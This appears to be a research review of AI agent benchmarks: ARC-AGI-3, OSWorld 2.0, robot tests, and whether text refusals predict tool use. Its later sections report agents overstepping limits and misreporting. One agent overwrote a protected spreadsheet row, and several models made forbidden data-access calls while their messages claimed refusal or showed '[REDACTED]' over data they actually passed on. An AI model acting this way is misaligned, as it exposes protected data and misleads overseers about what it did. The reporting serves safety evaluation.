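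Agents could also fail after finding the right idea. In ar25, Opus understood by step 4 that its movements were mirrored, and it won the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but it then drifted from this correct idea into invented rules about punching holes.

ARC Prize concludes that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory too early, whereas GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. This comparison is less reliable than the individual examples because the models played under different conditions. Opus played the normal test, but GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning there, so its replays came from a special mode that asked for more explanation. The analysis also didn't change the harness, so we can't tell from it how much of the trouble came from what the models could remember.

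### What the harness forgot

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that on 24 July the model scored 30.16% and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the previous record was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and that Opus 5 had translated the games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections.

Five days later, OpenAI argued that the official harness had held back the company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasons privately before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning after the move. The model could still see earlier boards and moves, along with its brief notes on them. Once this history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A board has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 boards, while a single level can take hundreds of moves.

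OpenAI switched on two features that its own products use. The first carries the model's private reasoning over from one move to the next. The second, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but the experiment is still the most direct evidence about the cause of the failures. The same model played games that were as wordless and new as before, and its score almost tripled when only its memory was changed. The Decoder set GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beside Opus 5's 30.2%, but these scores don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better, because it was tested on the easier public games and Opus 5 on the semi-private set.

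Missing memory could also explain some of the failures in the May replays. A player that has to work out the game afresh on every move is likely to keep reopening questions it has already settled, as GPT-5.5 did. It could also lose a correct theory, as Opus 4.7 did in ar25. But missing memory doesn't explain ka59, where Opus retained its theory and the theory was wrong.

### Two scores for one model

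In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own memory features, which for Astra are the two that OpenAI had switched on in July.

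Each of the headline scores is the best for its harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results, in per cent, were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on reasoning effort but doesn't rise steadily with it, since the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affects the score. A likely reason is that a model that keeps its earlier conclusions has less to work out on each move. The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

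The size of the difference started an argument about who deserved the credit. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, took the view in that title. One way to check is the test that egg syntax proposed in 2024, which is to put a weaker model into the same harness. OpenAI's July experiment comes close to this, because it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two memory features:

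| Model | Official or Standard harness | With provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Both the model and the harness matter. Better memory left GPT-5.6 Sol far below 99.9%, even on easier games, and Astra beat the older model by a wide margin without the better memory. Constantin's title is right that the last 37 points depended on the harness, but wrong if it means that any good model would have scored as well.

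The Standard harness score compares models from different companies when each has to choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model plays with the kind of memory it has in normal use. This is in one respect the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move.

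A harness that contained hints about the games would be a stronger worry, because such help can raise scores sharply. In a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from researchers at Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that handmade harnesses work mainly on the games their makers had in mind. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the boards, at least in that game, even though long strings of colour codes would probably have high perplexity. The Provider Adapter contains no game-specific strategies and uses general features that OpenAI also offers its customers.

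Claims from outside companies are harder to judge. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says that Opus 5 solved every level when its harness let the model search logs and write scripts. ARC Prize scored Opus 5 at 30.16%, so a verified result like this would be striking. But outside developers can normally see only the public games. The foundation has released a harness that gets 100% on those games just by replaying human play, so a perfect score on them can mean little.

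### How Astra kept track

Astra kept notes of its observations and plans. In s5i5, a game about extending and shortening mechanisms, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each pair is the colour of a part and the second is its new length. Other notes listed each control's coordinates and effect. In wa30, Astra recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and compact.

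Opus 4.7 missed this step in cd82. A note that a key turned something becomes useful once it is a rule the agent can refer to in a plan. Astra also made up for the games' lack of words by inventing some as it played.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a separate harness that let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to fight and to predict patrols. Another compared the predictions with what happened on the board. An agent that makes this comparison has a good chance of noticing a false theory like the one in ka59. The human testers had no such tools, so results from PRO-LONG are weaker evidence of how Astra compares with people.

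Even without code, Astra learned the games in surprisingly few moves. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

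### The results since September

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's results table, with entries up to 20 November 2026, includes these scores in per cent:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
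| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.82 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |

These entries don't specify a harness, so small differences between them may not mean much, but the gap between the top four and the rest is too large for differences in harness to matter. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solves 96.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which also use coloured grids and no words, but scores 2.55% on the games. The puzzles come with a few worked examples, whereas a player of the games has to create the examples by acting.

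The puzzles may also have become familiar to the models. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, even though the prompt didn't mention it, which suggests that its training data included many of them. The paper warns that a developer could generate millions of similar tasks and train on the solutions, so the hidden tasks would no longer be new. The same could have happened with the games between March and September. The hidden games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes this harder, but training on similar games could still have taught models general habits for exploring them. The scores alone can't show how much of the improvement came from such training.

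Mastering the games doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), an article from the Brazilian news site TecStudio, reports complaints that the model interrupts long tasks with odd questions and repeats steps in loops. These complaints are weak evidence, but Astra also scored 53 on a separate index of coding agents, the same as its predecessor. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra's result amounts to human-level general intelligence.

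### Games made of words

If wordlessness had caused the failures of early 2026, models should have done much better in games made entirely of text. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, tested 34 models on 122 text adventures. The player reads a description of a scene and types a short command such as "get lamp". As in ARC-AGI-3, the prompt gave almost no help, though it did tell the player to aim for the highest score and to try the "help" command when stuck. These were the best average scores in each collection, out of 100:

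| Collection | Games | Average length of a solution | Best ordinary model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 14 steps | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33 steps | 81.6 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 6 steps | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 42 steps | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Jericho | 54 | 87 steps | 9.5 | 13.4 |

Researchers built the first four collections as synthetic environments for testing or training agents. Jericho contains games that people wrote for others to enjoy. The models failed badly at these games even though every observation and action was in words. A player who followed the known solutions could have earned 57% of the points within the 100-step limit on each game, so the limit doesn't explain the low scores.

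Novelty doesn't explain these failures well either. One of the Jericho games is *Zork*, which fans have written about for decades. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned *Zork* by name in its reasoning, and Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that the models had trained on records of people playing it. Even so, no agent earned half the points available in the first 100 steps. Some models kept trying to open a door after finding another way round, and some went back and forth between the same few places.

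Some of the mistakes look like text versions of those in ARC-AGI-3. In ALFWorld, the player can hold only one object at a time. An agent that tries to pick up a second one gets the reply "Nothing happens", which is also the reply to every other failed command. Even the best agents often didn't work out the rule. They saw the effect of their action but didn't use it to build a model of the game.

Cui and colleagues' harness also deleted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning after each step, and they noticed that its later reasoning sometimes contradicted its earlier conclusions. Some of the low scores may therefore have the same cause as GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score. The TALES scores also predate the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3. They show that putting a game in words wasn't enough for the models of early 2025 to do well, but they don't show that text adventures are still out of reach. OpenAI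 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a long game with many written guides.

### Whether the trouble is wordlessness or novelty

Both kinds of game require the player to explore and then use what it finds. It is often hard to tell which of the two went wrong, because the same move can serve either purpose. In April 2026, *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* presented a way to measure the two kinds of error separately. The agent moves around a partly visible grid map and has to complete tasks whose order it must discover. Software can adjust the maps to make either exploring or using the findings harder. The error measure uses only the agent's actions, so it doesn't depend on whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it knows.

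Even the leading models had trouble with these maps, and different models made different kinds of errors. Models that reasoned did better, and small changes to the harness greatly reduced both kinds of error. This is consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 results, where better memory helped a lot.

Agents can get this balance wrong in either direction. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a limited budget for simulated laboratory tests with noisy results. They scrambled the data so that no model could answer from memory. Three models spent most of the budget retesting candidates they had already tried. Another model trusted single readings too much on one test set. Listing the untried candidates in the prompt reduced the retesting and, on real protein data, led two of the models to much better choices. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a search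 for the highest point of a hidden landscape. Models often settled on the first peak they found and spent the rest of their budget close to it.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that language models were useful for exploring a large set of actions when the actions had meanings, because the models could suggest which ones were worth trying. When a game's keys are unlabeled, a model has no such meanings to go on. This disadvantage matters mostly at the start of a game, before the player has found out what each control does.

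The results don't support blaming the failures on wordlessness alone or novelty alone. The models of 2025 failed at *Zork*, which has words and was probably familiar. Inkling 2 Small solves wordless puzzles, and by September GPT-6 Astra could play games that were wordless and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, new to it. In each failure, the agent had to discover hidden rules by acting and remember them over many moves. Novelty made this harder when models mistook a new game for a familiar one, as GPT-5.5 did in ls20.

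A more direct test would change one thing at a time in the same game. Researchers could give one group of agents descriptive names for the keys in cd82, such as "turn" and "dip", and let another group practise on similar games with unlabelled keys. If the names helped weaker models more than the practice did, the lack of words would be the bigger problem for them, whereas if the practice helped more, the bigger problem would be novelty. Both groups would need a harness that keeps their reasoning, because otherwise the test might mostly measure the effect of losing it.

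## Screens, simulated blocks and robots

Computer screens, blocks and robots leave an agent less room for error than the games in ARC-AGI-3, which wait for the player's move. An agent can fail in perception (working out what is there and where it is), choice (deciding what to do) or execution (carrying out the decision). The language model doesn't cause all of these failures, because a wheel can slip or a control program can move an arm badly after the model has chosen a good action.

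### From "click Save" to a coordinate

To click Save, an agent starts from a screenshot. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports a screen size of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels in the standard setup of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer work. The model finds the button in the image and writes its position as two numbers, either in a tool call or in a line of code such as `pyautogui.click(412, 305)`. Software moves the pointer there, clicks and waits three seconds, and a new screenshot shows the result.

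Suppose the Save button is 60 pixels wide and 24 high, which is about 0.07% of a screen with 2.07 million pixels. If the model aims at the button's centre, a click that lands 15 pixels too far right still hits it, but one that lands 15 pixels too low misses and may press something else. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes this kind of miss in AppAgent, a smartphone agent that could identify the right element and still fail because of a small error in position.

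More accurate clicking would not help with errors of planning or failures to check results. An agent makes a planning error if it clicks Save before correcting the total in the spreadsheet. If a box then appears asking for a file name, and the agent carries on as though it had saved the file, it has failed to check the result.

### An hour and a half of office work

The XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) to test agents on long tasks. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses using a policy document, emailed receipts, bank records and an earlier claim, and a new email arrives while it is working. Tasks in the original OSWorld take a person about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version of it.

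The researchers report two scores. Full completion counts only tasks in which everything is right at the end. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent meets, with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. These are some of the results, in per cent, with each model in its best setting:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
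| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6 | 22.1 |

A low completion rate could mean that agents usually miss one small detail at the end. The two scores for Opus 4.8 suggest otherwise. If its completed tasks earned full marks, the average for the rest was

$$\frac{54.8 - 20.6}{100 - 20.6} \approx 43\%$$

so a typical unfinished task was less than half done.

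In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The closest comparison is Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, which suggests substantial progress in three months, although the two tests may have used different settings. Astra's partial score doesn't show how many tasks the model finished and can't be compared with Opus 4.8's 20.6%.

### Where the computer agents went wrong

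The XLANG researchers read the records of the June runs and concluded that agents seldom failed because they couldn't click or write code. One exception was a travel-booking task with an advertisement that drifted across the page. The model found the close button in the screenshot and correctly chose to click it, but responded so slowly that the button had moved by the time the click arrived. If an advertisement moves 40 pixels a second and the model takes ten seconds to answer, the click lands 400 pixels behind. Only six of the 108 tasks involve such continuous movement.

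A purchasing task shows planning errors by two models that had all the information they needed as text. While the agent is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Claude Opus 4.7 left the protected row alone but missed a colleague's approval.

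In the expenses task, the agent failed to check its work. It read the rules, compared the charges with bank records and submitted the claim, but the claim could still contain wrong entries or lack documents. Every model analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes or repairing them.

According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents scored lowest when they had to infer unstated facts, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting sources or notice changes. That would make deciding what to do a bigger problem than vision, though vision was also a weakness. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 43.9% on tasks requiring visual or spatial precision, slightly below the 45–46% that it and GPT-5.5 scored on tasks that changed midway. In one design task, agents read the measurements from an engineering drawing but built a bracket that looked plausible and had the wrong geometry. Many tasks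 combine several of these difficulties, so the scores can't separate their effects.

Agents can avoid locating buttons by doing screen tasks through text. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to programs, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these methods and the visible interface. An agent that edits a file with a script doesn't need to find the Save button, but it also bypasses anything the interface would have shown or prevented, as GPT-5.5 did with the protected row.

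Agents also did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Still, only 11.1% of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour were easy for agents. The researchers attribute this to demands that people barely notice, such as closing a moving window or checking an edited video by eye.

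### Building with blocks

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) tests whether agents can learn to build structures with a simulated robot arm. The program gives the model the position and rotation of every cube in text, along with the target positions. The model can order the arm to pick up a cube and place it at given coordinates, with a planner working out the movement, or it can direct small movements itself. The setup therefore handles most of the perception and much of the execution for the model.

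The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, some of the strongest models available in March 2026. One version of each agent got a single attempt at a task. Another, called Reflexion, got three attempts and kept written summaries of what it had learned. The Reflexion agents averaged over 90% on 23 easy tasks, which needed only ordinary placements. On 27 hard tasks, almost every agent failed every time, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash with Reflexion, solved two.

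One hard task is a T made of three cubes, with one at the bottom and two side by side on top. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the centres of the top cubes are 2 cm to either side of the centre of the base. That puts each centre of mass exactly over the edge of the base, and the first cube falls off before the arm can add the second. The solution is to turn the base by 45 degrees. Its corners then reach

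$$\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 2.83\ \text{cm}$$

from the centre, so each top cube has 0.83 cm of support beyond its centre of mass.

*AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, 2026) reproduces the notes that Claude Opus 4.6 kept on this task. The model correctly noted that a cube with half its width over the base was barely stable. It then guessed that the two top cubes would hold each other up and kept trying to place them in the same way. After the last attempt, it mentioned "angling" as a possible but unlikely solution, and it never turned the base. The model had the right positions and a good diagnosis, but it failed to choose the right action to try. Gemma similarly failed to explore when it kept pressing familiar buttons.

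In another task, four cubes must form a square that stands on one corner. Opus noted that the centres of neighbouring cubes would be 4 cm apart and concluded that the cubes would just touch. That is true only if the cubes are turned to face each other. Otherwise, their centres are only 2.83 cm apart along each axis, so the 4 cm cubes overlap. Opus attributed the collisions partly to inaccuracy in one way of gripping the cubes, but didn't test this explanation. The mistake was again in its reasoning about what to do, though a correct plan would also have needed good execution, because the arm has to nudge the last cube into place.

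In a third example, two cubes must stay in mid-air, one on top of the other. The arm can do this by stacking them and then holding both at once. Opus proposed that there was an invisible base under the target, even though a cube it had placed there ended up on the ground. When this idea failed, it settled for getting only one cube into position.

Ghugare and colleagues argue that the agents' main weakness is exploration, both in physical experiments and in thinking of new plans. They contrast the agents with people who understand physics and still play around with blocks, citing two of themselves as examples. A comparison with people using the same text interface would be more informative. The researchers partly accept that coordinates in text are a poor way to understand a structure, but point out that the same models built easy structures with up to nine cubes.

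The agents' memory may have contributed as well. A Reflexion agent saw only the last five steps of its current attempt, plus its own summaries, so a wrong explanation in a summary could mislead the next attempt. The researchers ran each test once. All three models also predate those that mastered ARC-AGI-3, where better memory made a large difference, so newer models would not necessarily fail at the T.

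### A robot that delivers butter

Companies that build household robots often divide the work between two models. A language model decides what the robot should do next, and another model turns each decision into movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test the decision-making alone. The team at Andon Labs put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The model could tell the robot to drive a certain distance, turn, go to a point on a map, take a photo, wait or send a message, while ordinary software controlled the wheels.

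The researchers gave each model five attempts at each of six tasks. They also had three people operate the robot through a web page, without telling them the layout of the building. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| | Find packages | Identify the butter | Notice an absent user | Wait for pick-up | Plan a route | Whole delivery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
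| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

To identify the butter, the robot had to find the bag with a label about keeping food cold. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.1 picked out the right bag as the likely one and tried to get a closer look. It turned 45 degrees to the right and lost sight of the packages, then turned 90 degrees to the left twice. Now facing 135 degrees away from its starting direction, it reported that it was lost and returned to its base. It had read the clue correctly, and seeking more evidence was reasonable, but it chose the wrong turns. After the first turn, turning 45 degrees to the left would have restored the original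 view.

The route task limited each movement to 4 metres, so the model had to choose stopping points along the way. Models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen, even when a wall was in the way. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% score to luck, because failed attempts made the robot drift around a corner until the kitchen was within reach.

In the absence task, a user asked for butter but was no longer at the desk marked on the map. To succeed, the robot had to detect from its camera images that nobody was there, then ask where the user was or keep looking. Models failed in all 30 of their attempts. The scores don't show whether the models misread the images or identified the desk as empty but didn't treat that as important.

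Models also failed to wait for the user to confirm taking the butter. Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived and returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. The error was in choosing when to leave, which written text seldom covers. But the user had asked the robot to deliver the butter and go back to charge, without mentioning confirmation. The human operators also failed this task a third of the time, so the instruction was part of the problem.

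Outside the scored tasks, a model approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning to the staff, but drove too far and went over the edge. Its plan made some sense, but it controlled distance poorly. In another incident, the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was low, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept trying to dock and wrote pages of increasingly theatrical text, including a musical about docking. The original fault was in the hardware, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour in newer models.

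Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robot reasoning, scored below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues take this as a sign that such training doesn't improve practical intelligence much. However, the difference is only four of 30 attempts, and the two models may differ in size. All these results are from 2025, so they describe an earlier generation of models.

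### Robot models in video games

A vision-language-action model controls the robot's arm, a task that Butter-Bench left out. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the butter" as input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes robot commands as a special kind of language, although some models produce movements without action tokens. Most of these models, including RT-2, began as image-and-text models and were then trained on recordings of robots.

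*Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models, OpenVLA and two versions of π0, far from their training. It also tested the general models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All five received images from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, without any training on the games. At each moment of a recorded game, software compared the model's action with the one an expert program had taken, so the models never played the games themselves.

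The main measure was macro recall. For each of the $K$ possible actions, it takes the share of the expert's uses of that action that the model also chose, then averages these shares:

$$\text{macro recall} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{correct choices of action } k}{\text{expert's uses of action } k}$$

OpenVLA usually did best, with 9–12%, about the same as a program that always outputs the same action. Such a program gets 100% on that action and zero on the rest, for an average of $1/K$ across $K$ actions. Most of the games have nine or ten actions, so it would score 10–11% on them.

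OpenVLA favoured a few actions, especially doing nothing. The researchers had to convert its movement output into a button number, and the middle of its output range often corresponded to the button for doing nothing, which may partly explain the inaction. In some games, more than 80% of GPT-4o's answers were invalid.

Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models generalise poorly to unfamiliar tasks, and the scores clearly show that these models couldn't choose the expert's actions. But the test can't show which ability failed. The robot models were built for images of 224 by 224 pixels and received images enlarged from 64 by 64. The π0 models were also built to take further camera views and readings from a robot's body, but received zeros instead. A sensible action counted as wrong if it differed from the expert's. Perception, choice and the conversion into buttons all went wrong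 together, so the experiment is weak evidence of how these models would handle a new object on a familiar table.

### When the object moves

Newer tests change one thing at a time in tasks that suit a robot, and some of these changes do little harm. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that robot models usually cope better with new lighting and backgrounds than with a new camera angle or new starting positions. In simulation, *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that π0.5, a successor to π0, handled visual changes better than ACT, an older type of imitation policy. Changes in wording had little effect on ACT, but the same would be true of any policy that ignores its instructions.

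Object position causes more trouble. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) points out that many benchmarks place each object close to a fixed spot, so a model can succeed by memorising a movement. When the researchers placed objects at random, models still struggled with position even after training on 100,000 demonstrations.

*APT* (2026) explains that the LIBERO-PRO benchmark uses two tests to detect memorised movements. The first swaps the positions of objects without changing the instruction, and the second asks for a different object in the same scene. A robot that replays movements from its training fails both.

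*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with these changes and recorded where the gripper first closed. When the requested object had moved, five of the six almost always reached for its old place, which now held something else. π0.5 usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

When the instruction changed, three models ignored the change and went to the spot that was right for the scene's original task. The π0 family responded to the new object name, but usually went to where that object had been in training rather than where it was in the image. These models had in effect learned a location for each object name.

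The researchers next tested whether the models still tracked the object's position. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. After a wine bottle moved, the share of attention from its name to its new position in the image rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. In π0, attention did not follow the bottle. In PaliGemma, the image-and-text model from which developers built both, attention followed the bottle before any robot training. This suggests that π0 lost the ability to track objects while learning to control robots.

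Attention alone doesn't prove that a model uses what it has located, so Zhang and colleagues also blocked parts of π0.5. An instruction can affect its movements by two routes. On one, the words help pick out the object in the image, and the image then guides the arm. The other goes directly from the words to the movement. Counting only reaches that a memorised location couldn't explain, they got these results from 200 attempts with moved objects:

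| Change to π0.5 | Reaches for the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The image therefore helped the arm find the object, while the direct route steered it back toward the old place. With objects in their usual positions, π0.5 still reached them in 199 of 200 attempts when the researchers blocked the direct route. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict, because both routes led to the same spot.

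The researchers turned this finding into a correction that needs no further training. At each step of flow matching, π0.5 predicts a direction $v$. They compute the direction again with each route blocked and call the differences $v_g$ (the effect of the route through the image) and $v_d$ (the effect of the direct route). They then use

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the correction. Suppose that the object is on the right, and the model would move the hand 1 cm to the left. With the image route blocked it would move 3 cm left, and with the direct route blocked 1 cm right. Counting right as positive, $v_g = -1-(-3) = 2$ and $v_d = -1-1 = -2$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the corrected movement is $-1+2+2 = 3$ cm to the right.

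On a set of tasks with moved objects, this correction raised the share of attempts that reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share that fully succeeded from 16.6% to 40.8%. The number of successes was about three-quarters of the number of reaches both before and after the correction, so execution was fairly reliable once the arm had gone to the right place. The main fault in π0.5 was in choosing where to go, whereas in π0 it began with perception.

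### Many changes at once

In a new kitchen, the objects, their positions, the lighting and the camera's view all change at once. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 robot models on pairs of familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The average score was 32.9% on familiar tasks and 7.2% on unfamiliar ones. Nine of the 12 models scored zero on unfamiliar tasks that required them to combine abilities. A separate test, scored on a different scale, combined several kinds of disturbance. The average score fell from 16.5 with one kind to 2.9 with three.

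High scores on other benchmarks predicted these results poorly. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported success rate of 99.1% on the popular LIBERO benchmark, scored 8.0% overall and came second to last. The models also scored low on the familiar tasks, where their spatial reasoning was still weak, so novelty wasn't their only difficulty. The researchers tried to vary one ability at a time, but they acknowledge that moving an object can make it harder to see the object, plan the task and carry it out, all at once, so a low score can't always be traced to a single ability.

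Training greatly reduced these weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues used their results to choose new training examples for π0.5, then tested it on scenarios they had held back, where its generalisation score rose by 72.4 points. Under one combination of disturbances, its score rose by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 after training on single disturbances from another benchmark. The targeted training also used fewer successful demonstrations. A model of this design can evidently learn to handle such changes. But the researchers chose the examples after seeing where the model failed, so, as with Lv and colleagues' altered tools, the gain may not extend to unforeseen changes.

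## What an agent's words reveal about its actions

Researchers found the failures of computer agents and robots by checking the world after the agent had acted. Many safety tests check only text. A tester asks a model for help with something harmful, and counts the model as safe if it refuses or explains the danger well. To judge an agent by that result, the tester has to make an inference:

1. The model answers well when someone asks it about a hazard.
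2. Whatever makes it answer well also controls which tools it calls.
3. So the agent will act well when it meets the hazard in its work.

Developers mostly train and test a model's refusals in written answers. This training may not carry over to its tool calls, even though the model also generates those as text.

### A refusal and a forbidden call in one run

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested the second step on six models. They gave each model simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as drug trials and school records, and asked for data or actions that the field's rules forbid. Software compared every call with the rules and searched the model's last message for a refusal. These are the results with a neutral system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), as percentages of runs:

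| Model | Forbidden call | Forbidden call and a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 21 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 4 |

In about 30% of the runs where GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call, it ended with a refusal, so a tester who read only the last message would have passed those runs. For the other models the share was 5–11%, so a tester reading their text would usually have had some warning of the forbidden call.

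The reliability of a refusal depends on the model and its instructions. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79.3%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's. When the prompt required models to check that a request was authorised, this share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because a model could fetch the records, look at them and then decline to pass them on. This would still break a rule against opening the records, but the refusal would keep the data out of the message. Other cases are harder to excuse, as GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced private data with "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting the real values into a tool call.

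Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's low rate of forbidden calls mainly to its avoiding tools, because all six models usually broke a rule when they made any call. Comparing only runs with calls is a little unfair to Claude, because an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request often makes no calls, so the comparison leaves out many of its correct refusals.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) looks at a shorter interval, a single model turn. Across seven models, 33.6% of the harmful tool calls were followed by a genuine refusal in the same turn. A tool's result normally arrives only in the next turn, so the refusals were probably not a response to the data.

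### The same request with and without tools

The model had tools throughout those experiments, so the results don't show how well a chat-only test predicts an agent's behaviour. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests in plain chat, then matching requests with tools available. Software flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those that asked for protected data or lacked a required approval.

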